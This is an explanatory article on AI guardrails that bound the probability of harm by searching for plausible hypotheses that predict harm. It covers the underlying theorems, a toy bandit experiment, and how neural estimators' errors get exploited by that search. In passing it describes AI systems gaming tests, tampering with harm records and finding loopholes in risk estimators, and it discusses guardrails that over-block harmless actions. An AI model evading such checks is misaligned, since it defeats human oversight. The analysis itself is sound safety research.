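# How searching for plausible and harmful hypotheses exploits errors in learned estimators

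## Why would a safety system search for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm?

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that estimates the risk of an action proposed by an AI system and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the risk, because several hypotheses about the world can fit the same evidence equally well and still disagree about what an untried action will do. To handle this disagreement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed a guardrail that searches for a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and predicts harm, then judges the action by that hypothesis. In practice, neural networks would have to estimate both the plausibility and the harm, and a search for high scores tends to find hypotheses for which these estimates are wrong. These errors can make the guardrail block harmless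 actions or miss a real hazard.

Developers usually look for dangerous behaviour by testing a model before release. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes such tests as spot checks. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test shows much less, because conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers did not think of, and a model may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts. Bengio proposes instead to assess each action as it comes up, aiming for an upper bound on its probability of harm. This also serves a practical goal, since his organisation LawZero first wants to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

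The search for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm goes back to Bengio's February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The essay starts from a weakness of ordinary training, which tends to settle on one explanation of the data and ignore others that fit as well. If an ignored explanation is the correct one, the system can be confidently wrong about something that matters. A system that kept track of every plausible explanation could instead reject any action that at least one of them predicts will cause major harm. Because the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, at least one of them would predict any real danger. Bengio compares this with the worst-case thoughts that make a person hesitate before acting. The system would have to work out which explanations are plausible, then search them for one that predicts harm.

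### The committee and its most worried member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) turns this policy into theorems. It introduces the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories agree equally well with the data. Exactly one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member. When someone proposes an action, each member states a probability that it leads to harm.

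Suppose nine of the committee's ten members put the probability of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. If the committee averages the answers, it gets 6.9%, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold allows the action. But if the tenth member has the correct theory, that action does harm more often than not. If the committee instead takes the highest answer, 60%, the guardrail blocks the action. As long as one of the members is right, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest answer.

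For someone who cannot tell which committee member is more likely to be right, 6.9% is the fair probability to use when betting on harm. But it is an average over ways the world might be, so the probability of harm in the actual world could be higher. The highest answer does give an upper bound on that probability, but if one of the other nine members is right, using it means the committee has turned down an action with a 1% risk. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harm would be and how much useful work the caution prevents.

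Real committees include people with implausible theories, and a rule that always defers to the most worried member lets any of them veto a decision if their theory is alarming enough. The calculation therefore has to account for how credible each member is, which Bayesian statistics can measure.

A *hypothesis* is a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise and of what follows from an action. (The papers mostly call it a theory, and write it $\tau$.) Each hypothesis has a *prior* probability $\pi(\tau)$, its credibility before any data. It also gives a probability $P_\tau(D)$ to the data $D$ that the system has observed. The *posterior weight* is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the product of the two:

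$$w(\tau) = \frac{\pi(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}.$$

The *harm probability* $h(\tau)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\tau$ gives to a specified yes-or-no harmful event if the system takes a given action in a given context. In the simplest case, the hypothesis gives a probability to each state of the world that could follow the action, and a separate specification gives the probability that each state counts as harmful. Multiplying these two probabilities for each state and summing over the states gives $h(\tau)$. Ideally, a guardrail would use $h(\tau^*)$, the harm probability under the true hypothesis $\tau^*$.

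### Two rules for choosing the pessimist

Bengio and colleagues derive two ways to bound $h(\tau^*)$ without knowing which hypothesis is true. A small invented example illustrates both. Five hypotheses remain after the system has seen some data, and the system is considering one action.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |
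| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.0060 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.0280 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |

The average harm, weighted by credibility, is the sum of the last column, about 5.6%.

The *product rule* picks the hypothesis with the largest posterior weight times harm probability, and judges the action by the harm which that hypothesis predicts:

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau\, w(\tau)\,h(\tau), \qquad \text{block the action if } h(\tilde\tau) > C,$$

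where $C$ is the threshold. In the table the rule picks D and reports 0.70. The theorem behind it concerns independent data, meaning that every observation comes from the same fixed distribution and none influences the next. Under that condition there is some number of observations $N$ after which $h(\tau^*) \le h(\tilde\tau)$ always holds.

The proof takes two steps. As independent data accumulate, the weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1, so from some point on it outweighs every rival. From then on

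$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the truth has the largest weight, and the second holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ gives the bound. A hypothesis can therefore have a larger product than the truth only if it predicts more harm.

Before that point there is no such protection, and raising one hypothesis's harm probability can lower the reported harm. If the harm probability of hypothesis A in the table rises from 0.01 to 0.06, its product becomes 0.030, which exceeds D's 0.028, and the reported harm drops from 0.70 to 0.06. If D is true, the reported harm is now far too low.

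The theorem does not give the value of $N$, and the data do not show when the system has passed it. The logarithm of the ratio between the truth's weight and a rival's gives some idea of the scale. Each observation raises this logarithm, on average, by the relative entropy between the two hypotheses, which measures how differently they predict the data. A rival that starts with 150 times the prior of the truth leads by about 5 nats (units of natural logarithm). If each observation favours the truth by 0.05 nats on average, the truth needs about a hundred observations to draw level. It needs many more against a rival that predicts nearly the same data and differs mainly about a rare harm, and such rivals matter most for a guardrail.

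Independent data are also a poor description of an agent at work. What it sees depends on what it does, and what it does depends on what it has seen. For this case Bengio and colleagues use the *credible-set rule*: keep the hypotheses with enough posterior weight, and judge the action by the highest harm probability among them. To decide what counts as enough, rank the hypotheses from the largest weight down as $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ and choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The set $S_\alpha$ contains $\tau_n$ if

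$$w(\tau_n) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\bigl(w(\tau_1) + w(\tau_2) + \dots + w(\tau_n)\bigr),$$

that is, if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the total weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The guardrail blocks the action if the largest $h(\tau)$ in $S_\alpha$ exceeds $C$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set in the example contains A, B and C, and the reported harm is 0.05. Lowering $\alpha$ to $0.03$ adds D and raises the reported harm to 0.70. Lowering it to $0.005$ also adds E and raises the reported harm to 0.90. A designer can make the system more cautious by lowering $\alpha$, but the reported harm rises in jumps, each time a hypothesis that predicts more harm than the others enters the set.

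The guarantee involves a second number, $\delta$, the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If

$$\alpha < \delta\,\pi(\tau^*), \qquad \text{then with probability at least } 1-\delta: \quad h(\tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} h(\tau)$$

at every moment and for every action. The $1-\delta$ covers the whole run at once, which is a good deal stronger than a separate promise for each decision.

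If the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ is in the set of plausible hypotheses, the maximum harm prediction over the set is at least $h(\tau^*)$, the harm that $\tau^*$ predicts. Misleading data can lower the weight of $\tau^*$ for a while, but when the truth generates the data, the inverse of that weight, $1/w(\tau^*)$, never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which no buyer can expect a profit. If the price could multiply by $1/\delta$ with a probability above $\delta$, a buyer could expect a profit by waiting for that rise and then selling. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of $\tau^*$ never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, and an $\alpha$ smaller than this floor keeps $\tau^*$ in the set throughout.

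The same fact yields a version of the product rule for dependent data, but the bound is weak because it is the largest product divided by $\delta\,\pi(\tau^*)$. If the five hypotheses in the table started with equal priors of 0.2, and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is 0.028 divided by 0.01, or 2.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend the credible-set rule as safer or more useful, depending on $\alpha$, but note that its set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

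With the same priors and $\delta$, the guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.01. Of the three settings tried above, only 0.005 satisfies this. That setting also admits the least credible hypothesis on the list and gives a harm value of 0.90.

Keeping several hypotheses in play is particularly attractive when records of harm could be tampered with. Under one hypothesis, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred. Under another, it is 1 when somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the two predict identical data, so no amount of evidence changes the ratio of their weights from its prior value. Their predictions differ when someone, possibly the AI system itself, tampers with the records. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the credible set very probably still contains both hypotheses at that moment. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can then block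 the first attempt.

### Why the truth needs some prior weight

Both guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with a prior above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, so a hypothesis that the system excluded at the start stays at zero whatever the evidence.

The result can be worse than slow learning, because the system may never settle on an answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two biased coins which mirror each other. If one lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7/3, and every tail divides them by the same amount. After a hundred tosses, it is quite ordinary to have ten more heads than tails, which puts the odds at about 4,800 to 1. Later the tosses drift the other way, and the odds keep swinging for ever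 between near-certainty in one biased coin and near-certainty in the other.

If the harmful event is a tail on the next toss, its true probability is 0.5. While the system is almost sure that the coin is the heads-heavy one, the product rule and the credible-set rule with $\alpha$ at 0.01 both give a harm probability of 0.3. Both estimates are too low, and more data will not correct them.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note on the theorems, argues that nobody can independently check whether a realistic system's list of hypotheses contains the truth. Confirming that the list contains an adequate model of the world would require the kind of assurance about the system's world model that the guarantee was meant to provide. The note also claims that the guarantee has no approximately correct fallback when the truth is missing. That is slightly too strong for independent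 data, because the weight can be expected to concentrate on the listed hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. However, a hypothesis that predicts ordinary data well may still predict a rare harm badly, so the fallback is of limited use for a guardrail.

In the earlier essay, Bengio answers this objection by making the list enormous. The hypotheses are computer programs of any size and form, and a program that takes $L$ bits to write down has a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, so simpler hypotheses start with higher priors. Any explanation that a person could conceive is then on the list. This meets the objection in principle, but the condition on $\alpha$ then requires $\alpha$ to be extremely small. A hypothesis of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of roughly $10^{-30}$. With $\delta$ at 0.05, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$.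 The set could then hold an astronomical number of hypotheses, some of which would very likely predict disaster from almost anything. The designer also doesn't know $\pi(\tau^*)$, and so has to guess how small $\alpha$ must be.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a small problem they devised, the exploding bandit. A bandit is a standard machine learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and tries to collect reward. This one has ten arms, each with ten features that are either on or off and visible to the agent. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of those features that are on for that arm, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden vectors is a hypothesis,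 and the agent begins by giving them equal weight. It chooses arms at random with a preference for those it expects to give more reward, and updates the weights after every pull.

Harm occurs when a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The design imitates a situation in which the quantity an agent maximises, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

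The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds. One applied the product rule, and another applied the credible-set rule with a range of values for $\alpha$. A third used the posterior-weighted average of the harm probability. The fourth had access to the hidden vector, unlike the others, and used the true harm probability.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the credible-set guardrail rejected almost every action, so few agents died but few earned any reward, even with a lenient threshold. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected an action and agents often died. At a threshold of 0.1, the early deaths eventually reduced the reward too. The product-rule guardrail was about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$. No theorem supported it here, because the data were not independent and some different hidden vectors can describe the same rewards.

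The guardrail that used averaging did rather well, with no deaths at low thresholds. At higher thresholds its agents died often and generally earned less than those of the cheating guardrail. But even perfect knowledge doesn't help much when the threshold is loose, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each leave a 93% chance of dying. For middling values of $\alpha$, the credible-set guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward, and sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that searching for a pessimistic hypothesis works better than averaging, but it clearly shows that the results depend heavily on $\alpha$.

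A second measurement tested the bound itself, using an agent that chose arms uniformly, with no rejections or deaths. The theorem guarantees that the reported harm is at least the true harm with a frequency of $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$ or more, which is uninformative once $\alpha$ passes about 0.001. For larger values, the observed frequency was well above this guarantee, but the good overall result came from the less dangerous actions. When the true harm probability was 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate.

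The first step of an episode shows why a small $\alpha$ rejects nearly everything. The figures in this paragraph are calculated by hand from the published set-up and are not results from the paper. The explosion limit is the expected mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1. An arm with four features on has about a 7% chance of exploding, averaged over all 1,024 vectors. Under the vectors in which all four features give reward, its mean reward is 4 and the chance is about 45%. With $\alpha$ at 1/1,024 or below, the credible set contains every vector before the first pull, so the guardrail's estimate is 45%. The product rule also gives 45%, because with equal weights the vector with the largest product is the one with the largest harm. At a threshold of 10%, only arms with two or fewer features on are allowed, and in more than half of all episodes none of the ten arms has so few. Those episodes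 end before the agent has pulled any arm, so it cannot learn that the worst vectors are false.

The experiments used toy settings because, as Bengio notes, the calculations there can be exact. With 1,024 hypotheses, a program can apply Bayes' rule to each one in turn, so no neural network had to estimate a weight or a harm probability. The caution in these results therefore comes from the rules themselves, and any false alarms caused by estimation errors would add to it.

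### What the theorems leave open

Bengio and colleagues close with six open problems. The first is the overcaution just described. Simple hypotheses that remain consistent with any amount of data may predict harm from harmless actions, and it would be useful to bound how much this hampers an agent. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Another problem is that a full explanation of everything a system has observed is too large to handle efficiently, so they would like bounds that work with partial explanations, closer to the ones people give each other about what might go wrong. Harm also needs a definition that a machine can attach probabilities to, and the natural starting point is a specification in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

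The other three concern computation. Outside toy problems, nobody can list all the hypotheses, let alone apply Bayes' rule to each, so the system has to estimate posterior weights. Bengio and colleagues look to *amortized inference*, which means training a neural network in advance to give approximate posterior answers quickly, instead of calculating each one afresh. The guardrail must then find a cautious and plausible hypothesis while the agent waits. They would use trained networks for this search too, sampling hypotheses in a way that favours high scores. The last item is approximation error. A learned predictor will be imperfect and neural networks are open to adversarial attack, so they ask how to correct conservatively for the dangerous mistakes. They worry in particular that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

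*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research programme, defines a guardrail that does not use this search. It compares an estimate of the added harm with a threshold set conservatively to allow for estimation error. For the two rules above, the problem remains as the 2024 paper left it. That paper lists efficient search and approximation error separately, but they would be connected in a working guardrail, because the search would run over estimated weights and estimated harms and return whichever hypothesis scored highest. That hypothesis could have scored highest because it is credible and dangerous, or because a network has misjudged it.

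## What do the neural networks estimate, and how do they go wrong?

Outside toy problems such as the exploding bandit, neural networks have to estimate the two numbers that both rules need for each hypothesis. A *plausibility estimator* estimates the hypothesis's posterior weight, and a *harm estimator* estimates the harm probability under that hypothesis.

### Why exact weights are out of reach

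One simple kind of hypothesis is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and no loops. There are 29,281 such diagrams for five variables, and a computer can score them all. For ten variables there are about $4 \times 10^{18}$, and scoring them all at a billion per second would take more than 130 years.

The denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum over all hypotheses. The product rule doesn't need this sum because it only compares hypotheses with each other, and the prior times the probability of the data is enough for that. The credible-set rule compares each hypothesis with the total weight of everything ranked above it, so it needs much of the sum.

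Often even the probability of the data is unavailable. Many scientific models are simulators, programs that take some parameters and produce random data. Calculating the probability of a particular dataset would require adding up the probabilities of every random path by which the program could have produced it. A hypothesis written in ordinary language is even harder to work with, because it doesn't provide a formula for any probability.

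The traditional way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program moves from hypothesis to hypothesis in small random steps, following rules that make it visit each one in proportion to its posterior weight in the long run. The rules use only ratios of weights, so the sum in the denominator cancels. But MCMC is too slow for a guardrail, because the program can take a very long time to move between plausible hypotheses that are far apart, and it has to start again whenever the data change.

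### How amortized inference works

Amortized inference does the slow work in advance. With a simulator, we draw a hypothesis $\tau$ from the prior, simulate data $D$ from it, and store the pair. After repeating this many times, we train a network $q$ to give high probability to the hypothesis that produced the data, by maximising the average of $\log q(\tau \mid D)$ over the pairs. The best possible $q$ is the exact posterior. After training, the network turns real data into an approximate posterior in a single pass.

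Another method trains a classifier to distinguish genuine pairs of hypothesis and data from shuffled ones. If the classifier is perfect and gives a pair the probability $c$ of being genuine, then $c/(1-c)$ is the factor by which the data multiply the hypothesis's prior probability. An output of 0.99 gives a factor of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. An error of less than 0.01 in the classifier's output can therefore shift a log weight by 2.3 nats.

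A *generative flow network* (GFlowNet) is an option when the score of a single hypothesis is easy to calculate and only the sum of scores over all hypotheses is hard. It is a sampler that builds objects piece by piece and is trained to draw each finished object in proportion to its score. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the causal diagrams described above. The score $R(G)$ for a diagram $G$ is its prior times the probability it gives to the data, so a sampler that draws diagrams in proportion to $R$ draws from the posterior.

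The sampler starts with no arrows. At each step, the network gives a probability to every arrow that would not create a loop, and to stopping. Suppose $G'$ is $G$ with one more arrow. Training tries to make the following equation hold for all such pairs:

$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P(\text{stop} \mid G) \;=\; R(G)\,P(G' \mid G)\,P(\text{stop} \mid G').$$

Here $P(G' \mid G)$ is the network's probability of adding that arrow, and $P_B(G \mid G')$ is the probability of stepping back from $G'$ to $G$. The designer can fix $P_B$ beforehand, for instance by making every removable arrow equally likely to be removed. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the equation's two sides. If the equation holds everywhere, the sampler draws from the exact posterior.

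With two variables, A and B, there are three diagrams. Suppose the empty one scores 1, the one with an arrow from A to B scores 2, and the one with an arrow from B to A scores 1. The correct sampler stops at once with probability 1/4, adds the arrow from A to B with probability 1/2, and adds the arrow from B to A with probability 1/4. For the arrow from A to B, the left side of the equation is $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac14$ and the right side is $1 \times \tfrac12 \times 1$, so both are 1/2. This check doesn't require adding up the scores, because the equation involves only neighbouring diagrams.

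Deleu and colleagues compared their sampler with the exact posterior for five variables, using 100 data points from each of 20 randomly generated networks. The sampler's probabilities for individual arrows, and for chains of arrows, correlated strongly with the exact ones. This is good evidence for the method, but each of those probabilities is an average over many diagrams, dominated by the ones with the most weight. If the sampler got a weight of 0.0001 wrong by a factor of ten, the averages would hardly change. The guardrail's search, however, depends on the weights of individual hypotheses, which are often small.

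A harder test used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The score was the probability that a method ranks a genuine arrow above an absent one, based on a diagram from earlier biological work. Guessing scores 0.5. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and an older MCMC approximation 0.665. The network therefore lost a good part of the information that exact calculation could extract from the same data.

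Deleu and colleagues also found that training got harder as the dataset grew. With more data, a single arrow can change the score enormously, and the network has to reproduce those jumps. This is a problem for the guardrail because the theorem behind the product rule relies on plentiful data to concentrate the weight on the truth.

A GFlowNet does not directly give the probability of drawing a particular object. It can build a diagram with ten arrows by adding them in any of $10!$, or about 3.6 million, orders, and the diagram's probability is a sum over all of them. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) treats this sum as intractable and estimates it from sampled orders. The training loss is only a partial substitute for this probability. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that a small loss bounds the sampler's error, but the bound depends on how well training covered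 the possible objects. A sampler can therefore have a low loss on every object used in training and still miss a whole region of possible objects.

### A generator that proposes and an estimator that scores

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has since described a design that works with ordinary language. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives a non-technical account, and a 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets out the theory. The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a company calls its product safe, the data record that the company said so, and the system has to estimate whether the product is safe.

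The system has two learned parts. The estimator takes a question and a context, both in words, and returns a probability that should approximate the Bayesian posterior. The generator proposes statements that might help to answer the question. For example, if the question is whether opening a valve will cause an explosion, the generator might propose "the pressure sensor is stuck". The system then draws true or false for that statement, using the estimator's probability for it, and uses the estimator again to get the probability of an explosion given the result. It repeats this for other proposals and averages the explosion probabilities.

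The designers want the estimator to be neutral, so its training contains no signal about the consequences of its answers, but they allow the generator more freedom. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the pair to a powerful but untrusted prover and a limited but trustworthy verifier, because a misleading argument from the generator does no harm if the estimator evaluates it properly.

A search for harmful hypotheses would fit easily into this design. The estimator would give the probability of a hypothesis given the data and the probability of harm given the hypothesis and the action, and a developer could train the generator to propose hypotheses for which the product of the two is large. The comparison with provers and verifiers would then be weaker, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, while even a neutral estimator returns approximate probabilities that can be wrong. Training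 would reward the generator as much for finding an overestimate as for finding a real hazard.

### Too little training

The most common source of error is that training stops before the network matches its target, because examples or computing power run out or the network is too small. This affects estimates of both plausibility and harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that the exact posterior is intractable and that computing power limits how closely their estimator can approach it. Their safety theorem does not cover harms from uncoordinated errors of this kind.

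Researchers in sciences that use simulators have carefully measured how well neural networks estimate plausibility. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested whether approximate posteriors are overconfident. They drew true parameters from the prior, simulated data and used each method to compute the smallest region holding, say, 95% of its estimated posterior. Then they counted how often the region contained the true parameters. A method is overconfident at that level if its regions contain the true parameters in fewer than 95% of cases.

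The experiments covered seven problems, from a toy example to estimating the masses of colliding black holes, with between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. The amortized methods were checked on at least 5,000 new cases per problem. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets made this worse, but large ones did not reliably prevent it. The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than methods that fit one posterior at a time. Averaging five separately trained networks also helped but did not always remove the overconfidence.

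The credible-set rule depends on the same property, because its guarantee requires the true hypothesis to stay in the set. If a nominal 95% region contains the true hypothesis only 85% of the time, a designer who meant to accept a 5% chance of excluding it has accepted a 15% chance. However, the problems in the experiment had at most three unknown parameters. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or stronger behaviour with more parameters, but did not test this.

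More recent estimators are not usually overconfident when the simulator is correct and simulations are plentiful. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, developed training methods whose posteriors are often close to calibrated or too cautious. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) reports an amortized posterior over 16 parameters of double stars, whose credible regions contained the true values about as often as they should across 4,999 held-out simulations. *OneFlowSBI* (2026), which trained one model per task on 30,000 simulations, found good calibration on most tasks. The clear exception was an overconfident posterior on a task where the useful data are hidden among 92 coordinates of noise.

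These checks are possible because the experimenter chose the true parameters. For a hypothesis about the actual world, a developer has no comparable set of 5,000 worlds with known answers. The developer could test a guardrail's estimator on invented worlds, but would then have to argue that the results apply to the actual one. All these figures are also averages over randomly drawn cases, so they don't guarantee that any single posterior is accurate.

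### A wrong model

All the calibration results above assume that the simulator describes reality correctly. If it doesn't, the true hypothesis may be missing from the list, and then even exact Bayesian calculation can give a false one high probability, as in the coin example. An amortized network adds a second problem, which *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a description of a software package for amortized inference, explains by comparison with MCMC. A converged MCMC run returns the posterior of the assumed model, however poor that model is, but a network that receives data unlike anything its simulator produced may return something else, which may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

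*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) notes that accuracy can fall significantly when the simulator is wrong, and proposes learning a separate model of the difference between simulation and reality. *BayesFlow 2* describes correcting such errors as an active field of research.

A wrong model mainly makes plausibility less reliable. The harm probability $h(\tau)$ is defined as the probability of harm under hypothesis $\tau$, so a harm estimator can estimate it perfectly even when $\tau$ is false. But if every hypothesis on the list is false, accurate harm probabilities may be of little use.

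### Hypotheses unlike any seen in training

A search can propose combinations of claims that never appeared together in the training data, so training has not determined the network's estimates of their plausibility or harm. Experiments with images suggest that we shouldn't count on the network to give such combinations low scores.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that calculates an exact probability density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on unseen photographs from the same collection and on SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers. The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The network therefore assigned higher densities, on average, to the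 house numbers than to the kind of image it had trained on.

Multiplied by the 3,072 numbers in each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats. A difference of 1 nat multiplies a density by 2.7. The same thing happened with Glow trained on pictures of clothing (2.958) and tested on handwritten digits (1.833), and with two other kinds of network. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. However, a network trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the photographs than to the house numbers.

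Whether this counts as an estimation error is disputed. Suppose a model perfectly describes pure noise, in which each of 3,072 numbers follows a standard normal distribution. The image with every number at zero has the highest density, about 1,536 nats above a typical sample, yet the noise will practically never produce it. So a correct density can be highest for an image that does not look like the data. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews this explanation and two competing ones: that the models estimate densities badly, and that simple features shared by many kinds of images dominate the score.

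The dispute affects what the experiment implies for a guardrail. If the models estimate densities badly, the experiment is a direct analogy for a plausibility estimator that overrates strange hypotheses. If the densities are roughly right, it shows only that a high score is no evidence of familiarity. Either way, a guardrail can't safely trust the estimator wherever a density model rates the hypothesis as likely.

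Eight years later, researchers still treat the effect as unsolved in general. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) offers a correction based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the data are, and reports that it restores the expected order on ten pairs of image collections. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier families of corrections and proposes another approach. Better models may not help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which a density model gets steadily better at spotting foreign data as the model itself is made worse. It also finds that diffusion transformers, a more recent kind of image generator, can fail badly at this task.

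However, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that density is the best possible detector if the foreign data are spread evenly over all possibilities. Hypotheses from a search would not be spread evenly, because the search concentrates on high scores. The foreign images in all these experiments were ordinary pictures of something else. None came from such a search or had been deliberately perturbed to fool a network.

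### Scores that do not sum to one

Posterior weights must sum to one, but a network that scores each hypothesis separately isn't guaranteed to produce weights that do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. The classifier method above has the same weakness. Hermans and colleagues dealt with it by scoring a grid of parameter values and dividing each score by the total, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

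This is an error in the plausibility estimate, and its effect depends on the rule. Doubling every score affects neither rule, but uneven errors are more serious. In the earlier example of five hypotheses, with $\alpha$ at 0.03, hypothesis D had a weight of 0.04 and just entered the credible set, raising the reported harm to 0.70. Suppose the estimator doubles the weights of A, B and C but leaves D's weight correct. D's weight is now only about 2% of the running total of 1.94, which is less than $\alpha$, so D drops out and the reported harm falls to 0.05. With five hypotheses, we could detect the error by adding up the weights, which total 1.95 instead of 1, but we can't do this when there are too many hypotheses to list.

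### Scarce data on harm

Serious harms are rare, so a harm estimator has few examples to learn from. If an action causes harm once in 10,000 cases, a dataset of 20,000 cases contains two harms on average, and about one in seven such datasets contains none. More computing power does not help, because even the exact posterior is uncertain when there is little evidence. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

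The largest overestimates of harm probability are also possible for hypotheses that predict almost no harm, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A network can overestimate a true value of 0.7 by a factor of about 1.4 at most, but it can overestimate a true value of 0.001 by a factor of up to 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Errors in a hypothesis's weight can be even larger, since a true weight of $10^{-30}$ can be overestimated by up to 69 nats.

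### When one network gives both answers

In the LawZero design, the same estimator would supply both the plausibility and the harm of a hypothesis. Sharing a network between tasks is common. Deleu and colleagues used a common body with two outputs, one for adding an arrow and one for stopping. Sharing saves computation and lets training on each task help with the other. But if the network processes a hypothesis incorrectly, for instance as if the words "only if the backup also fails" were missing, the error affects both estimates. The hypothesis may then seem both more probable and more dangerous than it is.

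The product rule multiplies the two estimates, so their errors add on the logarithmic scale. Let $\varepsilon_w$ and $\varepsilon_h$ be the errors in the log weight and the log harm probability, with standard deviations $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_h$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in the log product is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_w + \varepsilon_h) = \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_h^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_w\sigma_h.$$

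If both standard deviations are 1 nat and the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 1.41 nats. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.90 nats. A combined error two standard deviations above zero then inflates the product by a factor of 44, compared with 17 for independent errors. If the correlation is negative, the errors partly cancel and sharing a network helps. These figures are illustrative, and the correlation in a guardrail of this kind appears to be unmeasured. A developer would not discover the correlation by testing the two answers separately, because each could have the same average error whether or not they tend to fail on the same hypotheses.

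## Why does a search find an estimator's errors when an average would not?

An error in one hypothesis's score usually makes little difference to an average. The average multiplies the error by that hypothesis's weight, and overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. A search for the highest score keeps only one hypothesis, so nothing cancels, and overestimating a hypothesis's score makes the search more likely to keep it.

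Suppose a hypothesis has 1% of the posterior weight, and a network overestimates its harm probability by 0.5. The estimated average harm probability rises by 0.005, but the highest estimate in a credible set that contains the hypothesis can rise by 0.5. However, averaging does not protect against an error that all the estimates share, or against a network that gives most of the weight to an absurd hypothesis.

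### The optimizer's curse

On the logarithmic scale, the product rule maximises the score $s = \log w + \log h$. The networks only estimate this score, as $\hat s = s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the combined error. Assume that each candidate's error averages zero, so the networks do not generally overrate or underrate hypotheses.

Let $j$ be the candidate with the highest true score and $i$ the candidate with the highest estimated score. Then $\hat s_i \ge \hat s_j$ and $s_i \le s_j$, and subtracting one from the other gives

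$$\varepsilon_i \;\ge\; \varepsilon_j.$$

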